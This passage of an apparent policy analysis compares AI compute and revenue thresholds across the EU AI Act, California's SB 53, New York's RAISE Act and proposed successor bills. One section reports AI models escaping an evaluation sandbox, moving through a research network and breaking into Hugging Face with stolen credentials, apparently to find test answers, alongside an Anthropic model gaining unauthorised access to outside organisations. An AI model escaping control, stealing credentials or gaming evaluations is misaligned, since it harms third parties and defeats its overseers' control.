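| SpaceXAI | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26. Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26 (high-precision estimate) | Yes | Large frontier developer with at least two frontier models |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview: about 15,000 H100 chips (company statement), no total | Probably | Unclear |
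| Amazon | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B: 1.8 × 10^25 (high-precision estimate) | Yes | Unclear; no known model above the line |
| Reflection AI | Beam: perhaps 8.9 × 10^24 (rough estimate from chip time) | Probably not | Not on the strength of Beam |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | None | Unclear | Lighter duties if either has begun a run above 10^26 |

The first eight companies easily meet the revenue test, since each had revenue far above $500 million in 2025 with affiliates included. Affiliates matter most for SpaceXAI, because SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet counts toward its total. The other seven meet the test whether or not a large investor controls them. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic, but both labs meet the test on their own sales.

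OpenAI and Google have no model with a published figure above 10^26, so the case for calling them frontier developers is indirect. A single qualifying run is enough, however long ago it took place, and runs of that size are now well within reach. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic use in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. With all of them running at half their peak speed, it would reach the American line in a little over three days:

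10^26 ÷ (700,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 289,000 seconds

OpenAI and Google have very likely each trained at least one general model for the equivalent of three days at such a site. But one can infer little from this about any particular model. Anthropic has access to that much computing power, yet McCandlish disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less.

Meta's position is similar but less certain. Behemoth, its largest training run with a public estimate, used an estimated half of the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta is therefore a frontier developer under those laws only if its newer Muse Spark models crossed the threshold, and there is no reliable compute figure for them.

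Microsoft announced in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview, one of its own general models, on about 15,000 H100 chips. At half their peak speed, that many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 16 days and 10^26 in 156 days. The model is therefore probably above the EU threshold and probably below the American one. Microsoft has since had plenty of time to train a larger model. Selling access to OpenAI's models doesn't affect whether Microsoft is covered, because only the compute a developer uses to train its own models counts. The same applies to Amazon selling access to Claude.

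The lack of any estimate for Amazon is only weak evidence that its own models are small. Epoch AI searched exhaustively through recent releases by seven companies with large amounts of hardware, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but not Amazon. At most, Epoch checked Amazon's releases briefly, as it did for a larger group of companies.

The three laws differ most for labs with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had each raised at least $2 billion by the middle of 2025, enough to pay for many training runs of 10^26 operations. If either has started such a run, it probably has only the lighter duties in California and New York, but it would have the full upper-tier duties in the EU if it intended to place the model on the market there.

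Companies that fine-tune other developers' models could add a few names to the EU column, as Cursor's Composer 2 probably does.

The laws have so far had little effect on most of the models with public estimates, because those models are too old. All 33 on Epoch's list date from before August 2025. If they were already on the EU market by then, their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply with the AI Act. Grok-3 and Grok 4 came out before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they needed no transparency report. The laws apply fully to models released in 2026, but hardly any of those have public estimates.

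### What the companies' own conduct suggests

Companies know how much training compute they have used, so how they deal with regulators is some evidence of whether they think a law covers them. In August 2025 the Commission published the first list of signatories to its Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. NVIDIA was not on the list. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

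Signing the whole code is weak evidence of how much compute a company has used, because the signatories also included small European companies that had surely never trained a model near 10^25 FLOP. xAI's choice is stronger evidence, because the one chapter it signed concerns only models with systemic risk, and a company that thought it had no such model would have had little reason to sign it. Meta's refusal to sign does not affect its coverage. It has to meet the same duties and show its compliance some other way.

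In California, the clearest sign that SB 53 covers a company is a framework the company has written for the law. Anthropic published one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and so accepted that it was a large frontier developer. OpenAI appears to accept that it is one too. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework for a new coding model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and apparently did not argue that the law didn't apply to the company or the model.

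Other frameworks are harder to interpret. All eight of the large companies in the table had published some kind of frontier safety framework, or a draft of one, before California passed its law. Most had promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework on Amazon's or NVIDIA's website therefore does not show that either company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. New York's register of large frontier developers should be better evidence, though it won't show which of a company's models exceed that threshold.

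### Whom the AI Office has asked for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish account of a Commission briefing on 1 September. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Questions about copyright and transparency went particularly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training content.

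The Commission has not released the names. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests to the news outlet without naming the companies. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients.

Receiving a request does not show that a company is in the upper tier, because the AI Office also supervises ordinary general-purpose models, and 30 is about twice the largest number of upper-tier providers that the code's chairs expected. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the upper-tier duties. Each recipient can therefore tell from its letter how the Office classifies it, but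 the public cannot.

The evidence is better for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says that the Office questioned both companies about incidents from the summer: the break-in at Hugging Face, and a case in which a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Reporting serious incidents is an upper-tier duty, so OpenAI seems to think that at least one of its models is in that tier.

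Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts nonetheless disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. According to 虎嗅网, the agents in OpenAI's case ran during internal testing, apparently on models that OpenAI did not plan to release, so the Act's exclusion for research may apply. OpenAI is clearly an upper-tier provider because of the models it sells, but not every model it trains is necessarily in the upper tier.

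### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

Leading developers treat training compute as a trade secret because it would reveal to competitors how efficiently they train. None of the three laws requires them to publish it. Providers give the Commission a figure when they notify it of an upper-tier model, but the notification is not public. The transparency reports required in California and New York have no entry for compute.

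Researchers have three main ways to estimate it, and each has become less reliable for the newest models.

The most accurate is the formula based on parameters and training tokens. It works for a model like Llama 3.1-405B, for which Meta disclosed 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not normally publish either number for their leading models. Even when a developer publishes both, the formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, which can account for much of the total.

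If the numbers are missing, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score on each one and takes the median. When it tested the method by hiding the known figures for some models and estimating them, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the American threshold of 10^26.

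The errors can also put a model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-v2 took 10^24, and its estimate was 4.6 times as high. The method tends to overestimate compute for efficient developers because it assumes that every developer gets about as much capability from its compute as others do. McCandlish says people make this mistake about Anthropic. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, a group that includes most of today's leading models. These models do extra computation while answering, so they may score higher than their training compute would suggest.

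The last approach starts from a company's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use. These totals do not show how much went into any one model, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, labs spend heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long run. It also notes that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any other model at the time, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Ranking models by capability would therefore not have shown which one used the most compute.

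Public data on training compute is therefore poorest for the frontier models these laws target. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that Epoch's indirect estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, and that half of the models she wanted to chart had no estimate. Most of those were frontier models, and almost none of the leading models from the past year had even a rough figure. With an error of that size, an estimate of 10^26 could mean a true value of 3 × 10^24, below both thresholds, or 3 × 10^27, far above both.

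### Proposals for checking them

The simplest proposal comes from Ritchie and her colleagues at Our World in Data, a research publication, who want AI companies to publish the training compute of every model. She argues that the companies could do so within a day, because they already need the numbers for regulatory reporting. This would show which side of the compute thresholds each company places its models on. Each figure would still depend on what the company chose to count, so it would help if all of them followed the Commission's rules on synthetic data, discarded attempts and earlier versions. The public would also still have to take the companies' word for the figures, as it does now with McCandlish's statement.

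The three civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the EU to be able to verify such declarations itself. The AI Office already has the power to demand documents, so it mainly lacks the staff and technical means to audit them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, with each entry recording the type of work, type of chip, chip-hours, user, model and data involved. Auditors would check the database, and the company would publish the share of its compute that went to each purpose. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to deceive them.

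They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development by showing that a company had moved compute away from making its models more capable. The same records could help enforce a training threshold. An auditor could add up every entry for a model, including entries for earlier versions and for text that other models generated for it, which would also fill the two gaps in McCandlish's figure.

The auditor would still have to convert chip-hours into operations, and the result depends on how efficiently the chips ran. At half of their peak speed, 56 million hours on H100 chips come to 10^26 operations. At 30 percent, the same hours come to only 6 × 10^25, too few for the model to be a frontier model in either state. So the auditor would also need utilisation records. For most models this precision would not matter, because even an error of a third changes the result only for models close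 to a threshold, which may include some of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The main obstacle to auditing compute figures is that companies would have to show auditors some of their most closely guarded information, including what they are training and on which data. A regulator could instead ask only for the total compute behind each released model and inspect the underlying records for a few models chosen at random. Companies would then risk being caught if they reported a false figure, but they wouldn't have to reveal every experiment. SB 53 doesn't give California officials even that power, so when a company decides that a model is below 10^26 operations and files no report, officials depend on the company's own count.

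## Who can change the thresholds, and the proposals to do so

The compute figures in all three laws date from 2023, and the procedures for changing them differ. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California and New York, the numbers are written into the statutes, so the legislatures have to pass a new law. None of the thresholds had changed by early December 2026, but the pressure to change them has grown. Critics in the EU call its threshold of 10^25 operations outdated, and a new Californian bill would adopt the same figure.

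### Amending the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, without going through the full legislative process. Under Article 97, it first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

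The Commission can change its other compute figures more easily. The 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for modifiers appear only in its guidelines, which it can revise without anyone else's approval.

Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to amend the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become cheaper and more models pass 10^25 without being among the best. Better algorithms let a developer reach the frontier with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

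The calls for an update seem to come mostly from the first concern. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise the figure, and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The Commission had not committed to a change, though a review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays an internal note seen by the news service MLex. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a new figure, and the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left the old one in place.

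It is hard to say what the new figure should be. Suppose the Commission wanted the threshold to be as close to the largest training runs as it was in December 2023. If those runs have grown about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, three years of growth gives:

10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

No model with a public estimate, including Grok 4, reaches that level. A smaller rise to 10^26 would match the American threshold, but on McCandlish's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then fall outside the presumption, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The Commission would have to designate those models individually.

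Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also has a drawback, because additional mediocre models will enter the upper tier each year and the AI Office will have to deal with their notifications. A better answer might be to keep the figure and let a provider contest the presumption again once newer models have clearly overtaken its own. That would probably require amending Article 52, which the Commission cannot do by delegated act.

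### Annual recommendations in California and New York

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature does not have to follow the recommendations.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a faster procedure. It would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. The legislature later removed that power to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and replaced it with the department's yearly report. This keeps the decision with elected politicians and gives companies plenty of warning, but the thresholds can stay out of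 date until the legislature acts.

The department must recommend definitions that align with any that federal law adopts, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a compute threshold before training because they plan their runs in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because developers keep the totals secret. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check, but a start-up planning a long training run cannot be sure what its sales will be when it releases the model.

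The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed yet. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, counts the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend changes and make rules. An agency with general rulemaking power normally cannot replace a number that the legislature has set, so the office probably cannot change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds by itself. Its rules could still affect whether models near the compute threshold are covered, for example by settling whether the operations used to generate private training data count toward the total.

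### California's November review and the Hugging Face break-in

A separate Californian review, which Governor Newsom ordered in September 2026, had a much wider scope. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

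Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to act on most of this. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The proposals in the announcement include no new compute or revenue figure. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", which, read literally, would include small start-ups that build AI apps. The wording is probably loose, because the bills that followed apply only to developers of frontier models.

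The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the best-known one, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that linked their test environment to the internet. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the test answers.

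McCandlish has blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the break-in unregulated, but SB 53 would probably not have required a report even if every model involved had been far above that threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a high minimum of casualties or damage.

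The remaining possibility is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. If the models also deceived OpenAI's monitoring, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, calls it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, had to be reported.

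So a lower compute threshold alone would not have fixed the problem. The Department of Technology cannot fix it through its yearly report either, because "critical safety incident" is not one of the three definitions it reviews.

### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would change the compute threshold and the incident rules. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on its text, that the bill would lower the threshold for models to 10^25 operations. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, the bill would also replace the revenue test, defining a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

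The tenfold cut would bring in many more models. On Epoch AI's list, two models are above 10^26 FLOP and 33 are at or above 10^25. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's words "has trained", older models will count too. NVIDIA would then be a frontier developer because of Nemotron-4 340B, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Cursor probably would be too, since its own share of Composer 2's training used roughly the same amount of compute.

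The new size test would matter mostly for companies between the old threshold and the new one. At the hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, so almost any company above today's threshold would also meet the spending test in the year it trained the model. A run of 2 × 10^25 costs about $22 million. A start-up could do such a run, spend well below $100 million that year, and face only the lighter duties.

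However, the bill would make those lighter duties heavier. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Reportable incidents would include the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Bauer-Kahan's office describes these as duties of developers in general. The only measure it mentions specifically for large developers is that the state would assign evaluators to work inside the company. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) likewise describes the bill as covering more companies and more of the development process.

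Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. The bill does not appear to change the compute threshold. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, it would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports, open to independent verification, on how they divide their computing among research and development, reducing risk, and serving customers. It would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems.

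Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that SB 27 targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Unlike a fixed number, a test based on rank does not go out of date as training runs grow. But a company's status would depend on what its competitors did, so it could not be sure in advance whether it would be covered. The sixth-fastest lab would also be exempt, however dangerous its models were.

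Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both bills, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. Mowshowitz, who strongly favours AB 1, expects it to pass in roughly its present form once its technical problems are fixed. He also endorses SB 27 but thinks it will meet some very good objections. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). AB 1 could not apply before January 2028 unless the legislature passes it as an urgency measure, which takes a two-thirds majority.

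AB 1 would not change New York's threshold. If it passed and New York's legislature did nothing, a developer that released a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have to publish a transparency report in California but not in New York. Illinois would presumably have to amend its own law too. AEI explains that the Illinois law combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the other two do.

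### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

AB 1's new compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules cover large developers' models at or above that level, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation on AI safety.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, so the rules would also cover far less capable systems. He warned that this would help established companies, because small firms and independent developers would bear costs that well-funded labs can easily absorb.

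The first part of Sacks's argument looks weaker now because, four days after Sacks made it, McCandlish disclosed that some Claude models that had advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP. For those models, the proposed threshold and the frontier differ by less than a factor of ten. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude them, and one near Sacks's figure of 10^27 would exclude every model with a public estimate.

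On the second part, Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000. But a size test that limits the rules to large developers mostly solves this problem, because a small firm could then train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on any duties. The new duties would fall on large companies with models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, including Anthropic.

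A size test does not remove every cost to small firms, because investors and customers may still expect them to follow the same practices. Some venture capital investors worry about such indirect costs for the companies they fund, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. A start-up that builds on a large developer's open model might also have to wait longer for the model if the developer must test it first. These effects seem modest next to the direct cost of compliance.

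Sacks's objection is stronger against AB 1 than against Anthropic's proposal, because AB 1 imposes some duties on every developer above 10^25. The start-up with the $22 million training run would have to assess its model and be ready to report an incident within a day. That is a burden for a small company, but it is reasonable to ask a company that spends $22 million training a model to find out whether the model is dangerous.

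### Research spending as a size test

Federal lawmakers have also tried to define a large developer by its spending. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to PRIA's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI during the previous 36 months. "Very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to use licensed outside verifiers at least every six months.

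Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. The AB 1 column assumes that AB 1's other definitions follow SB 53.

| Hypothetical company | SB 53 now | AB 1 | H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue over three years, $500 million a year in AI spending and a model at 3 × 10^26 | Covered, not large | Large | Not large: too little revenue |
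| Retail group with $60 billion in yearly sales, whose lab spent $300 million last year, its first, on a model at 2 × 10^26 | Large | Large | Not large: too little AI spending |
| Software company with $8 billion in yearly revenue, $2 billion a year in AI spending and no model above 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Large | Presumably not covered |
| Start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue, $60 million a year in AI spending and a model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered, not large | Presumably not covered |

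Spending seems a better measure than revenue of whether a company can afford safety work, and a spending threshold also covers labs that have raised billions but sell little. The FRONTIER Act loses part of that advantage because it requires revenue as well. However, its 36-month period improves on SB 53, since one bad year would not end a company's coverage.

The weakness of a spending test is that someone has to decide what counts as AI research. A company could book its engineers' salaries under product development, and a private company's accounts are not public. The first version of New York's RAISE Act partly avoided this problem by counting only the compute for final training runs, valued at published cloud prices. New York dropped its spending test in March 2026, and Bauer-Kahan proposed a broader one for California that December.

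The FRONTIER Act would also let an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department change the thresholds by rule, with a review at least every two years and at least 180 days' notice of any change. This is faster than California's procedure. However, PRIA mentions only a power to raise the thresholds. With only that power, the official could exempt more companies but, if training became much more efficient, could not cover a dangerous model that fell below the thresholds.

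As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Transformer reported in December that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. If a federal definition became law, California's Department of Technology would have to start from that definition, so its recommendations could conflict with AB 1.

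### Measuring capability instead

Compute and money are proxies for what lawmakers care about, so a more direct test would measure what a model can do. The EU's upper tier already uses such a test, high-impact capabilities, but lacks agreed benchmarks for it. LexisNexis lists criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission put aside in February, though it was uncertain whether that meant none would appear in 2026.

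The main difficulty with basing thresholds on a model's abilities is timing. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, but it can test abilities only once there is a model, and some of the risks the laws address, such as a model escaping control, can arise during development. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that decide its legal status, or make little effort to find out how capable it is. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly, so a score that identified the best models in 2025 may be ordinary two years later.

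Capability tests work better as a second step. A compute threshold could decide who has to run the tests, and the results could decide who has the heavier duties. The developer of a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to pay for evaluations but do little else. The EU's presumption is fairly close to this, although the provider must meet all the duties while the Commission considers its evidence.

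Lawmakers can also set lower compute thresholds for models trained on particular kinds of data. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, cites US Treasury rules on investment in Chinese AI companies, which prohibit certain transactions involving models above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if developers trained them mainly on biological sequences. President Biden's revoked executive order used 10^23 for biological models. None of the three frontier laws sets a lower threshold for particular kinds of data. All three also exclude narrow models, so they would not cover a specialised tool for designing viruses at any compute threshold.

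### Efficiency and stopping just below the line

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, accept that regulation needs clear numerical thresholds but argue that training compute is the wrong thing to measure, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. If a similar technique worked at the frontier, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train would take about 5 × 10^25, and neither state law would cover it.

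The effect is easy to estimate. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

Suppose g is 3. A level of ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in a year, 3.3 × 10^25 in two years and 1.1 × 10^25 in three. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 therefore keeps that ability covered for about two more years:

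log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If efficiency doubled each year instead, the lower threshold would postpone the problem by 3.3 years. Either way, AB 1 would probably need another amendment before the end of the decade.

Efficiency is a stronger argument for lowering the American thresholds than the European one, because the laws have different purposes. The EU's upper tier is for the *most advanced* models. A model with today's best abilities will be ordinary by 2029, and the Act's definition suggests that it should then leave the tier. The state laws address catastrophic risk, and a model that can help someone make a nerve agent in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029.

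The other common objection is that companies will stay just below the thresholds. Brookings reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where developers keep their training compute just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a developer who stops training early to avoid the rules may release a more error-prone and harmful model than it otherwise would have.

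Neither work names a company that has done this, and most developers have little incentive to. A lab that planned a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut four-fifths of it to avoid SB 53, and would probably lose far more in sales than it saved in paperwork. A lab that planned 1.1 × 10^26 might be tempted, since cutting about a tenth of the run would hardly affect the model. But for the same reason, leaving that model uncovered would do little to weaken the law unless many labs did the same.

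The claim that models kept below a compute threshold would be less safe is only partly convincing. A developer near the threshold can shorten the early training and keep the later training that makes the model behave well. For example, a model with 50 billion parameters that has used 9.8 × 10^24 of the EU's 10^25 FLOP has 2 × 10^23 FLOP left, enough to fine-tune it on nearly 700 billion tokens. That is far more than ordinary safety training needs, though long reinforcement learning runs could use it up.

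They also fear that compute thresholds will push developers toward efficient designs just to avoid regulation. This seems a minor concern, because the price of compute already gives developers a strong reason to use less of it. Halving the cost of a $100 million training run saves $50 million, and avoiding a transparency report adds very little to that.

Deliberate avoidance is more plausible in a company that is already a frontier developer. It could keep one expensive flagship model and distil its other products from it, which would avoid most transparency reports with little loss of capability. A size test does not address this. A lower threshold covers some of the distilled models, and the EU can designate the rest if it notices them.
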